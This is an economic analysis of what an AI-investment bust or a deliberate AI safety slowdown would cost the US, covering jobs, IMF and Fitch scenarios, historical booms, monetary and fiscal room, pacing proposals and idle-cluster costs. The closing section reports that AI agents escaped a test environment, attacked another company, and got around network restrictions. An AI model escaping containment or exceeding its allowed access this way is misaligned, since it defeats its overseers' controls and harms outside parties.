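The effect on job growth would be easier to see. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the construction and manufacturing industries in the table added 244,000 jobs, more than a quarter of the 885,000 added across the whole economy, according to figures published in November. This is an upper limit on AI's share. As with GDP, that contribution would disappear if building merely levelled off. Lichtenberg reports that in November 2026, non-residential trade contractors, metal fabricators and electronics makers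 together added about 15,000 jobs. Without those, the economy would have lost about 21,000 jobs that month instead of 6,000.

### Jobs lost through spending and credit

Far more people work in businesses that sell to households than in data-centre construction. If shareholders cut back after a crash, restaurants, hotels and travel companies would be among the first to lose sales. Leisure and hospitality employs 17 million people, so a 1% cut in its workforce would eliminate 170,000 jobs, more than half of Goldman's figure for data-centre construction. The industry already lost 31,000 jobs in November.

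Tighter credit would reduce hiring before it caused many layoffs. A dental chain that cannot renew its loan probably won't dismiss its dentists, but it may not open its next clinic. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). A 5% drop would mean about 268,000 fewer hires a month, even if layoffs did not rise. Fewer people would quit in such a market, which would offset part of the loss.

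#### Okun's rule

Adding up these effects business by business is hopeless, so economists usually go from lost output to unemployment with a rule of thumb that Arthur Okun published in 1962:

rise in unemployment rate ≈ coefficient × percentage loss of output

The loss is measured against a baseline, the path forecasters expected without the shock. The coefficient is below one because companies respond to weak sales partly by cutting hours or keeping staff they don't fully need, and because some people who lose jobs stop looking for work. Okun's own work implied a coefficient of about 0.3, and more recent estimates for the US are mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

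A coefficient of 0.5 also matches Furman's simulation of the AI boom, in which data centres and share-price gains together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. For an output loss of 1.5%, a middling figure for a serious bust, the rule gives:

0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 percentage points

Unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 4.75%, or 1.3 million more people out of work in a labour force of 170.5 million. With Okun's original coefficient of 0.3, the increase would be 770,000 people.

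Some evidence supports the lower figure. The halt in investment described earlier removes 0.9% of GDP, or about $290 billion a year. Divided by 480,000 jobs, that is about $600,000 of output per job, three times the average for the economy. Even if the job count is too low, AI investment appears to support few workers per dollar, because so much of the money goes to chip-design profits and software. But restaurants and shops support many workers per dollar, and a large part of a 1.5% loss would come from lower household spending. A coefficient near 0.5 is reasonable for AI investment and household spending combined.

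The unemployment rate could also understate job losses, as it did in November. If one in four people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, a rise of 1.3 million in the number of unemployed people would mean 1.7 million lost jobs.

### Employment after the 2001 bust

The dot-com bust is the nearest precedent. The US lost about 2.7 million payroll jobs between early 2001 and August 2003, or 2% of the total, and employment did not return to its old peak until early 2005. The recession lasted only eight months, and about a million of the jobs disappeared after it officially ended.

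Okun's rule fits this episode fairly well. GDP grew by about 1% in 2001 and 1.7% in 2002. If the economy could have grown by 3% a year, it fell 3.3% short over the two years, and the rule, with a coefficient of 0.5, predicts a 1.7-point rise in unemployment. The actual rise was about 2 points, from 3.9% to 6.0%. Unemployment rose this much even though GDP never fell far, so a slowdown can hurt workers without causing a deep recession.

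Manufacturing lost around 2.8 million jobs between early 2001 and early 2004. This was more than the whole economy's net loss, because health care and other services kept growing. Makers of computers and electronics cut their workforce from about 1.9 million to 1.3 million. The technology bust was only one cause of job losses in this period. The attacks of September 2001 hurt travel, and competition from Chinese imports closed factories outside the technology industry.

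The losses varied widely across the country. The San Jose area, the centre of Silicon Valley, lost roughly one job in six and took until the middle of the 2010s to regain its peak. Many of its companies recovered much sooner, but they hired elsewhere or needed fewer people.

A 2% loss of jobs today would be 3.2 million. One reason to expect fewer is that American makers of computers and electronics now employ only a million people, about half as many as in 2001, so much of the job loss that American factories suffered then would now occur in Taiwan and South Korea.

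Construction workers are more exposed this time than in 2001, when those who lost work could turn to homebuilding. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year, and a housing boom followed. Residential builders and trades employed 40,000 fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier, so there is room for a similar recovery if mortgage rates fall. But electricians usually earn less wiring houses than working on a data-centre site with a deadline, and the houses may be in another state.

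### Would a halt save jobs from AI?

AI also removes jobs, so a halt might preserve some that better models would have replaced. The most direct count is Goldman's tally, cited in Lichtenberg's article, of layoffs that companies attributed to AI. The total was 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, which is 0.3% of all layoffs and discharges at October's rate.

Monthly counts of announced job cuts blamed on AI have varied too much to show a trend. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about automation than falling sales.

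The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people who were never hired, so layoff figures don't capture it. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause.

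The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused most of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do much office work unsupervised. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were shrinking after hiring too many people in the pandemic. A trend projected from the 2010s, when interest rates were low and those companies were growing fast, may also have been too high. Professional and business services have also added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, while AI improved a great deal.

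Better evidence comes from comparing workers who differ in their exposure to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries. Goldman finds that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

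Goldman modelled AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026. A halt that ended this drag completely would save 132,000 jobs a year, so it would take almost ten years to make up for the 1.3 million people it would put out of work by the Okun calculation. If better models would have displaced 100,000 workers a month instead, the halt would break even in 13 months. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman expects low hiring and low firing to last through 2027 and displacement to grow after that. The case for a halt as a way to protect jobs therefore depends on a forecast about future AI, as does the investment in data centres.

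#### Existing models would stay in use

Even the saving of 11,000 jobs a month is doubtful, because companies could keep using the models they already have after investment halted. A quarter of US workplaces used AI in the latest Census survey, and many have barely begun to reorganise work around it. If labs stopped training and offered their spare computing power to customers at lower prices, automation with existing models could speed up.

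A recession might also lead firms to replace workers with existing AI models. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the loss of routine jobs in the US since the 1980s was concentrated in recessions, and that those jobs did not come back in the recoveries. A manager who has put off replacing a customer-service team may do it when sales fall. A halt would mainly protect jobs that future models could do but existing ones cannot.

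A halt would also hurt different people from those it helped. An electrician in Louisiana would lose her job in the first year or two, while an accountant in Chicago might keep a job he would otherwise have lost to AI several years later.

### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment research firm Citrini in February 2026, describes nearly the reverse of an AI bust. It is a scenario, not a forecast, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI succeeds so well that companies replace large numbers of office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, which hurts other companies' sales, so those companies automate too. Software companies default on their private-credit loans, and well-paid homeowners who had looked like safe borrowers struggle with their mortgages. By the date of the memo, unemployment is 10.2% and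 the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

With today's labour force, an unemployment rate of 10.2% would mean about 10.6 million more unemployed people than in November 2026, eight times as many as in the Okun example. Lost wages account for much of the difference. A household that loses $100,000 of share wealth might spend $1,000 to $3,000 less a year, while one that loses a $100,000 salary has to cut far more once its savings are gone.

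The scenario's weak point is its assumption that little would counteract the job losses. If AI makes services much cheaper, customers have more money to spend on other things, and the Federal Reserve and Congress would very likely act if unemployment passed 7% or 8%. Nothing in the data for late 2026 resembles the scenario so far. Layoffs are near record lows, and job openings are rising in finance and professional services, two of the fields most exposed to AI.

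A halt in investment would not necessarily prevent AI from replacing many office workers. AI could be good enough to do their jobs while competition between labs keeps its price too low to cover the cost of the data centres. Investors would then stop building data centres, and the electricians who work on them would lose their jobs in the same years as the office workers.

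## How large the total damage could be

The losses from cancelled projects, falling share prices, tighter credit and layoffs overlap, so adding them up would overstate the damage. An electrician's lost pay, for example, would count once as lower investment and again as lower household spending. A single cut in interest rates would also offset part of every loss. Economists therefore put all the shocks into one model and compare the result with a baseline. The two most detailed scenarios for an AI bust, neither of which is a forecast, put US output about 1.5% and 2.8% below baseline, or roughly $490 billion and $910 billion a year at the economy's current size.

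### The IMF's scenario, layer by layer

Scenario B in the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (April 2026) starts with investors deciding that AI will raise productivity less than they had hoped, then adds the consequences in three layers.

| Layer | Main assumptions | US GDP in 2026 | World GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Total investment falls 3%, mostly in US technology | −0.3% | −0.2% to −0.3% |
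| Share prices and credit | Shares fall 20% in the US and 15% elsewhere; US companies pay 0.75 points more to borrow | −1.2%, together with the next layer | −0.6% to −0.7% |
| Government bonds and the dollar | Long-term yields rise 0.3–0.5 points in rich countries; investors want fewer US assets | | about −0.3% |
| Total | | −1.5% | −1.2% |

All the results are deviations from the IMF's baseline. The 1.2% for the two financial layers is the US total minus the investment layer.

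Only a fifth of the first-year US loss comes directly from lower investment, because so much of the equipment is imported. In the IMF's opposite case, a further surge in AI investment, US investment rises by 2–4% in 2026–27, but imports rise by 2–3%, and GDP gains just 0.2% in the first year and 0.5% in the second.

The investment shock is also fairly small. Total US investment is about a fifth of GDP, so a 3% fall is roughly 0.6% of GDP. That is a third of Goldman's figure for AI investment in 2026, so a complete halt in AI investment would be about three times as large. The IMF meant the shock to undo the recent rise in technology spending, but that spending has kept rising since April. The GDP loss from the investment shock doubles to 0.6% in 2027 while the financial shocks gradually fade, so finance accounts for less of the damage in the second year than in the first.

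The largest effect is on household spending. In the IMF's model, lower share prices reduce US consumption by an amount equal to 1% of GDP. Households owned about $63 trillion of shares at the end of March, so a 20% fall would cost them $12.7 trillion. A spending cut of 1% of GDP would then equal about 2.5 cents for each dollar lost, which is near the top of the range of other estimates. If Furman's estimate of 1 cent is right, spending would fall by 0.4% of GDP, and the total loss would be nearer 0.9% than 1.5%.

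The third layer matters less for the US than for other countries. Weaker demand for American assets lowers the dollar by 6%, which makes US exports cheaper and slightly more than offsets the harm from tighter credit. Europe's exports become more expensive relative to American ones, and output in the euro area falls by 1%. China's output falls by only 0.3%, partly because it manages its exchange rate against the dollar, so its goods become cheaper too.

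### A loss against baseline is not always a recession

In October the IMF expected the US to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If output starts at 100 and the April shocks arrive in 2027:

100 × 1.023 × 0.985 ≈ 100.8

Growth for the year would then be 0.8%, which puts Scenario B on the border of a recession. The IMF treats annual growth below 1% as consistent with a mild recession like that of 2001, because output can shrink for two or three quarters even if growth for the whole year is slightly positive. The IMF also gave a 35% probability of a US recession in 2026, but this covered every cause, including the war in the Middle East, not just an AI bust.

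In September 2026, the rating agency Fitch modelled a scenario in which the US economy contracts. According to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*, US shares fall by 35% over six months, other markets fall by 15%, and investors lose confidence. US GDP shrinks by 0.6% in 2027, and in the second quarter, the worst, it is 1.5% lower than a year earlier.

Comparing this with the IMF's figure requires converting it into a loss against a baseline. If output starts at 100 and would otherwise have grown by 2.3%, it ends at 99.4 instead of 102.3, which is 2.8% lower. Under Okun's rule, with a coefficient of 0.5, that loss would raise unemployment by 1.4 percentage points, or about 2.4 million people.

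Most of the gap between the two results comes from the assumed fall in share prices, which is 20% for the IMF and 35% for Fitch. If the IMF's financial losses grew in proportion to the fall, a 35% drop would raise them from 1.2% to 2.1% of GDP. Adding the 0.3% from investment gives 2.4%, not far from Fitch's 2.8%, so the two organisations seem to agree fairly well on how an economy responds to a crash.

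| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result for the US | Result for the world | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026, in StartupTalky's *IMF Cautions World* | AI disappoints | Not given | Growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 | Loss against baseline |
| IMF, April 2026 | Investment −3%, US shares −20%, dearer credit | GDP 1.5% lower in 2026 | GDP 1.2% lower in 2026 | Loss against baseline |
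| Fitch, September 2026, in Investment Executive | US shares −35% in six months, other shares −15% | GDP shrinks 0.6% in 2027 | Growth below 1% in 2027 | Actual growth |
| IMF, October 2026, in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) | US investment falls, shares crash, the dollar weakens | Not given | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | Loss against baseline |
| Caldwell, at Morningstar | AI companies cut spending sharply | At worst, a mild recession like 2001 | Not given | Judgement about actual growth |

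The IMF's estimates of the damage have grown since January, when its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026) forecast world growth of 3.3%, or 2.9% if AI disappointed. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, warned that a sharp repricing would reduce wealth and consumption and might spread through the financial system, according to Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025).

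The bust in the October scenario may be deeper than the one in April's, even though the figures, 1.3 points and 1.2%, are nearly the same. The April figure is the gap in the level of output in the first year. The October figure is the cut to growth in 2028 alone, so if the bust began in 2027, the gap in output by the end of 2028 would be larger than 1.3%. The IMF published the bust scenario alongside two more favorable ones, in which AI raises productivity smoothly or chip shortages delay the gains, and did not rank the three by likelihood.

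Fitch's result for the world is the most alarming in the table because, apart from the financial crisis and the pandemic, the world economy has not grown by less than 1% in a year since the early 1980s. Canada and Mexico, which sell much of their output to the US, would each lose more than 2% of GDP. World growth already depends on fewer countries than it did. Kurtenbach notes that 32 countries supplied 95% of it in the IMF's October report, compared with 54 in April.

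A bust could also have different causes. The executive summary of the IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warns that competition could hold down AI companies' prices, and so their profits, even if the technology delivers its productivity gains. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, and the economy's lasting gain would help offset shareholders' losses. According to 凤凰网, the IMF added in October that a complex AI program escaping control or a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI could also trigger a bust.

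### What the models leave out

The IMF's economists chose how much companies' borrowing costs would rise, but in a real bust defaults would help determine the increase. In 2007 and 2008, the gap between the interest rates paid by American companies with good credit ratings and by the government widened by more than five percentage points, about seven times the 0.75 points in scenario B.

A larger rise in interest rates can do disproportionately more damage. Suppose a manufacturer earns $8 million a year before interest and has to refinance a $100 million loan. At 6%, it pays $6 million in interest and keeps $2 million. If the rate rises by 0.75 points, it keeps $1.25 million and stays in business. If the rate rises by 3 points, it owes $9 million in interest and defaults. The second increase is four times the first, but multiplying the number of defaults from the first by four would still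 give zero. Standard forecasting models handle small shocks much better than thresholds like this one, and the calculation above cannot capture such thresholds because it only scales up the IMF's results.

Forced sales and panic are missing for the same reason. *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (金融界, 2026), which summarizes the IMF's financial stability report, warns that an AI correction could reach global markets through financing links between companies and through investors' holdings. But the size of that effect depends on contracts that few outsiders have seen, so nobody has a good way to model it. Fitch acknowledges that its loss estimates would be larger if financial conditions tightened more than it assumed.

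Some omissions make the estimates too pessimistic. A model with one stock market cannot represent software shares rising while chip shares fall, as they did in September. Scenario B also covers only the damage from lost spending and finance, because the IMF's baseline included no productivity gains from AI that could be lost.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test uses larger figures, with share prices falling by 54% and unemployment reaching 10%. Each year the Fed designs a hypothetical severe recession and calculates whether the large banks would have enough capital left to keep lending. Its rules call for unemployment of at least 10% in that recession, so the figure would have been similar without an AI boom. The test is useful evidence that the banks could survive a deep recession, but it is not evidence that an AI bust would cause one. It also excludes the private-credit funds and insurers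 that hold the riskier data-centre debt.

The Fed has not published an estimate of the damage an AI bust could do. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", which could slow the economy and raise unemployment noticeably. The Fed's staff has begun to evaluate scenarios for AI's effects, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

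### How earlier investment booms ended

Because the models barely account for panics, economists also look at history. The earlier booms that the BIS compares with AI all ended in recession, but the damage varied greatly, and much of the variation depended on who had borrowed.

In the 1830s American states borrowed to build canals and set up banks. Credit tightened in 1837 and again in 1839, and the downturn lasted for years. The canals did not earn enough to pay the interest, and by 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted.

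British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Construction did not peak until 1847, because investors had bought their shares in instalments and the railway companies kept demanding the remaining payments. Long-term commitments to buy computing power could similarly keep construction going after a crash today, which would help workers but drain money from companies that could no longer afford the payments.

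The American railway boom ended more abruptly. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in September 1873 after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Other banks failed, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. The recession that followed lasted until 1879 and is the longest in the official American record.

Electricity is the hardest precedent to use because the boom of the 1920s ended in the Great Depression, which most economists blame mainly on bank failures and bad monetary policy. Heavily indebted companies that owned power utilities, such as Samuel Insull's group in Chicago, collapsed in 1932, and their investors lost their money even though the technology was sound. By 1935, Americans were using more electricity than before the crash.

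After the dot-com boom, US growth fell by 3.1 percentage points, from 4.1% in 2000 to 1.0% in 2001. If growth slowed by that much from the 2.3% the IMF expects for 2027, the economy would shrink by 0.8%, close to Fitch's result. Growth in 2000 was unusually fast, though, and would probably have slowed somewhat anyway.

These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember the booms that ended badly. Investment in American oil and gas wells fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, after the price of oil collapsed, and the US had no recession. Some oil towns and lenders suffered, but the wider stock market held up and drivers saved money on petrol. AI investment is larger and supports far more stock-market wealth, so a similar fall could well do more damage. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will exceed $10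 trillion in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP. That is more than the railways, the power grid or the internet required, according to 凤凰网. The estimate assumes that the boom continues, and much of the money would never be spent if a bust came in 2027.

### Why 2001 was mild and 2008 severe

The severity of a recession depends on more than how far share prices fall. The S&P 500 fell by 49% between 2000 and 2002 and by 57% between 2007 and 2009. In the first case, US output fell by less than half a percent from its peak and unemployment reached 6.3%. In the second, output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

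The 2001 and 2008 downturns differed partly in who had borrowed against the assets that fell. A household with $200,000 of shares and no debt still has $100,000 after prices halve, but a household with a $200,000 home and a $180,000 mortgage owes more than the home is worth once its price falls by more than 10%. In 2001 most losses fell on shareholders, many of them fairly wealthy, and house prices kept rising. In 2008 millions of middle-income families lost most of what they owned and had to cut their spending by far more per dollar lost.

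The lenders were also financially weaker in 2008. Some investment banks had only about $3 of their own capital for each $100 of assets, so a 3% fall in the value of those assets could wipe out their capital. They had also bought many of the assets with loans that came due within days. When their lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks had to sell whatever they could. The telecoms companies that failed after 2000 also defaulted on large debts, but the losses were spread across many creditors and few banks were in danger.

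Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 140 years of data for 17 countries and found that deeper recessions and slower recoveries usually followed asset bubbles fed by rapid lending. Debt-financed housing bubbles were the most damaging.

An AI bust would at first resemble 2001 more than 2008. Most of the wealth at risk is in shares, the largest hyperscalers can repay their debts, the big banks have plenty of capital, and many private-credit funds can limit withdrawals. But it would be more dangerous than the 2001 bust because households have more to lose. The ratio of their share wealth to income has more than doubled since 2010, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026). The AI industry has also been borrowing very quickly, and housing may not recover as readily as it did after 2001.

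A loss of 1.5% to 3% of US GDP seems a reasonable range for a serious bust. A loss on the scale of 2008 would require additional shocks, such as the failure of important lenders, which the evidence does not rule out. Capital Economics' much smaller figure, a 0.3-percentage-point reduction in growth, fits a pullback in which share prices and credit hold up fairly well.

### How far the Federal Reserve could help

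The IMF's estimate of a 1.5% loss already includes some policy support. In its model, the Fed responds by setting interest rates lower than in the baseline, tax bills fall along with incomes, and benefits rise with unemployment. Subtracting these effects again would count them twice. A further adjustment for policy would make sense only if policymakers could do more than the model assumes or would have to do less.

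They would begin with less room than before the last two busts.

| Before the bust | Late 2000 | Mid-2007 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's interest rate | 6.5% | 5.25% | 3.75–4% |
| Inflation | about 2.5% | about 2.5% | about 3.5% |
| Government budget | Surplus of about 2% of GDP | Deficit of about 1% | Deficit of about 7.5% |
| Public debt | just over 50% of GDP | about 65% | 124% (2025) |

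The budget figures for 2000 and 2007 cover the federal government, while the IMF's figure for 2026 also includes states and cities. But the deficit is much larger today by any definition.

The Fed cut its rate by 5.5 points after the dot-com crash and by just over 5 points in 2007 and 2008. It could now cut by a little under 4 points before reaching zero. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that markets expect a quarter-point increase on 9 December, which would give the Fed about 4 points to cut. If each point of cuts eventually adds half a percent to GDP, 4 points would add 2%, enough to offset most of the losses in the scenarios, though only after a year or more. Once its rate reached zero, the Fed could still buy bonds to lower long-term rates, as it did after 2008 and in 2020.

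Inflation could make the Fed hesitate to cut rates, and the situation has worsened since the IMF built its scenario. In April the IMF expected the Fed to lower its rate gradually to about 3.1% by the end of 2027. Instead the Fed raised it by a quarter point in September and left it unchanged in October, according to Morningstar's *Fed's Williams Says Still Work to Do* (2026). The Fed also hesitated in 2008. The day after Lehman Brothers failed, when consumer prices were more than 5% higher than a year earlier, it left its rate at 2%. Three months later it had cut the rate to close to zero.

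John Williams, president of the New York Fed, gave the clearest recent account of the Fed's thinking in *The Economic Mixdown*, a speech on 23 November that Sahm (2026) quotes at length in *Work to Do*. Williams put inflation at about 3.5% and attributed it to tariffs, conflicts in the Middle East and elsewhere, and "robust demand" for some goods and services because of the "surge in AI-related investments". He expected inflation to slow to just above 2% in 2027 and reach the Fed's 2% target in 2028, but said there was "still work to do" to get there.

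A bust would remove one of Williams's three causes of inflation. A weaker dollar would make imports more expensive, but inflation in the IMF's scenario is still below the baseline. Sahm's reading of the speech also suggests that the Fed could change course quickly. Williams expects inflation to fade mostly by itself while growth stays strong, so Sahm regards the rate increases as insurance in case it does not. The Fed would have little reason to maintain that insurance against overheating in a slump.

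Sahm notes that some other officials fear people have begun to expect higher inflation for years to come. If workers and companies set pay and prices on that basis, inflation could stay high even while unemployment rose. Tariffs and oil prices could also raise inflation during a bust, and Williams concedes that monetary policy "cannot move ships or reopen pipelines and refineries". The Fed would then have to choose between its goals of stable prices and high employment. It would probably still cut interest rates, but more slowly than in 2001.

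Warsh has suggested in the past that AI will let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut interest rates, according to Rugaber. A bust caused by disappointment with AI would weaken that argument, though rising unemployment would be another reason to cut rates.

The Fed could also cause the bust by raising interest rates. Duprey points out that higher borrowing costs might force AI companies to cut their capital spending. Gourinchas warned, in remarks reported by Axios, that continued exuberance might require tighter policy, as in the late 1990s. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, and technology shares began their long fall in March 2000. Economists still argue about how much the rate increases contributed to that fall. If higher rates did set off an AI bust, the Fed could reverse them, but it could do little about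 a bust caused by customers who won't pay for AI.

### What Congress could add

Lower interest rates work slowly and help borrowers most. Congress can send money directly to households and the unemployed, who are likely to spend it, and can target places where the losses are concentrated, such as counties that depended on a data-centre site.

Government debt does not make a large stimulus impossible. The 2009 stimulus law cost about 5.5% of a year's GDP, which would be $1.8 trillion now. If the government borrowed all of that at 5%, it would pay an extra $90 billion a year in interest, less than 0.3% of GDP. The IMF already projects that the debt will rise from 124% of GDP in 2025 to 142% in 2031, and the new borrowing would add about five or six points.

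US government bonds have usually risen in price during crises because frightened investors want a safe asset, which lets the government borrow cheaply to fund a rescue. The danger is that investors instead demand higher yields. Scenario B assumes an extra 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on long-term bonds in rich countries. With US government debt at 124% of GDP, an extra half a point would eventually cost the government 0.6% of GDP a year, about $200 billion, as it replaced maturing bonds. It would also raise mortgage rates, which the Fed would be trying to lower. Britain had a small version of this problem in September 2022, when unfunded tax cuts pushed up long-term yields by more than a percentage point in days and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market.

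A bust would worsen the deficit even before Congress responded, because tax revenue from capital gains and share-based pay falls quickly after a crash. Federal income tax receipts fell from about 10% of GDP in 2000 to under 7% in 2004, partly because of the crash and partly because of tax cuts. The BIS wants governments to restore their finances while growth is still strong, arguing that discipline in one area of policy gives the others more room to act. The US is doing roughly the opposite, running a deficit of 7.5% of GDP while the economy grows at 2.3%.

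How quickly the government helped would depend on politics as much as on money. Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks in March 2020, when almost everyone agreed that the victims were not to blame. In September 2008 the House of Representatives at first voted down the bank rescue, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Congress would probably help laid-off electricians quickly, as in 2020, but resist at first a rescue of AI companies or their lenders, as in 2008. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one lab failed, others would take its place. That argument is sound for a single failure but weaker if several labs fail together, because the same loss of customers and credit would also threaten their replacements.

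## What a deliberate safety slowdown would cost

A safety slowdown could do less damage than a bust, because customers and lenders may still think AI is worth the money, and a rule can apply to a single activity, such as training the next model. The cost depends mainly on which activity the rule stops, how long it lasts, and whether investors believe it will end.

### What the proposals would stop

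A call for an AI slowdown briefly pushed down chip shares in September 2026, but the slowdown it proposed would have stopped very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted labs to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try to get authoritarian countries to join.

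The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Government or licensed testers could also block both the training and the release of a model, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

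Such a wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the older model:

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If the new model would let researchers work 1.5 times as fast, they lose 30 days in a 90-day wait, because they could have done the same work in 60 days with the model. If it would triple their speed, they lose 60 days. The rule therefore delays research most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is the situation Amodei fears.

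Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which sets it back less than five days per model at a speed-up of 1.5. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also taken two steps that set it back more. It has postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

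OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. This would cost nothing until a lab had to stop at a threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

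Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their September 2026 bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the pause would cover only the most advanced systems, which would then need federal approval before deployment.

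| Proposal or action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | Nothing at once; labs would improve models more slowly | Training, sales and construction |
| Amodei's outline of a law | Use of a much stronger model to build the next for 60–90 days; training or release that fails a test | Sales of approved models, safety research, construction |
| Anthropic's own steps | Pre-training of one model for at least six weeks; general release of new advanced models | Sales of existing models, safety research |
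| OpenAI's principles | Progress past a threshold without adequate safeguards | Everything below the threshold |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently; advanced development until a regulator is ready | Less advanced AI, construction |

The bill could cost far more than the table indicates because it defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might decide that some models already on sale qualify. The labs could then lose present revenue as well as future models, and existing customers would be cut off even though the slowdown was meant to spare them.

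The length of the pause is also uncertain. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the agency took a year to open, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a pause as well, but the word can mean anything from two weeks at one company to several years across the industry, so it alone gives little idea of the cost.

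### The price of an idle training cluster

A lab that stops training still has to pay for its chips. Take a one-gigawatt data centre at Epoch AI's cost of $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If the hardware lasts six years, the rest lasts 20, and investors require a 10% return, the yearly cost is:

hardware: 30 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁶) ≈ $6.9 billion

building and power supply: 14 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻²⁰) ≈ $1.6 billion

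The total of $8.5 billion a year is about $23 million a day, or roughly $1 billion for a six-week halt. The calculation leaves out electricity, which costs $3.6 million a day by Rasgon's figures. The lab would save most of that during a halt.

The owner owes that money whether or not the chips are busy, so the loss from idling them is the work they would have done. The loss is much smaller if engineers can move the chips to other work. Anthropic can use its cluster for safety research, experiments or customers while it waits to pre-train its next model. Its entire research and development compute cost about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026. Leaving all of that compute idle for six weeks would waste $2.3 billion, or 13% of the company's third-quarter revenue, but the delay affects only part of the compute.

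#### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. In late July it stopped for two weeks after thousands of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 September another agent got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training again, and stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

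The second halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for the models, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Together, the halts would have cost about $580 million for each gigawatt that stood completely idle.

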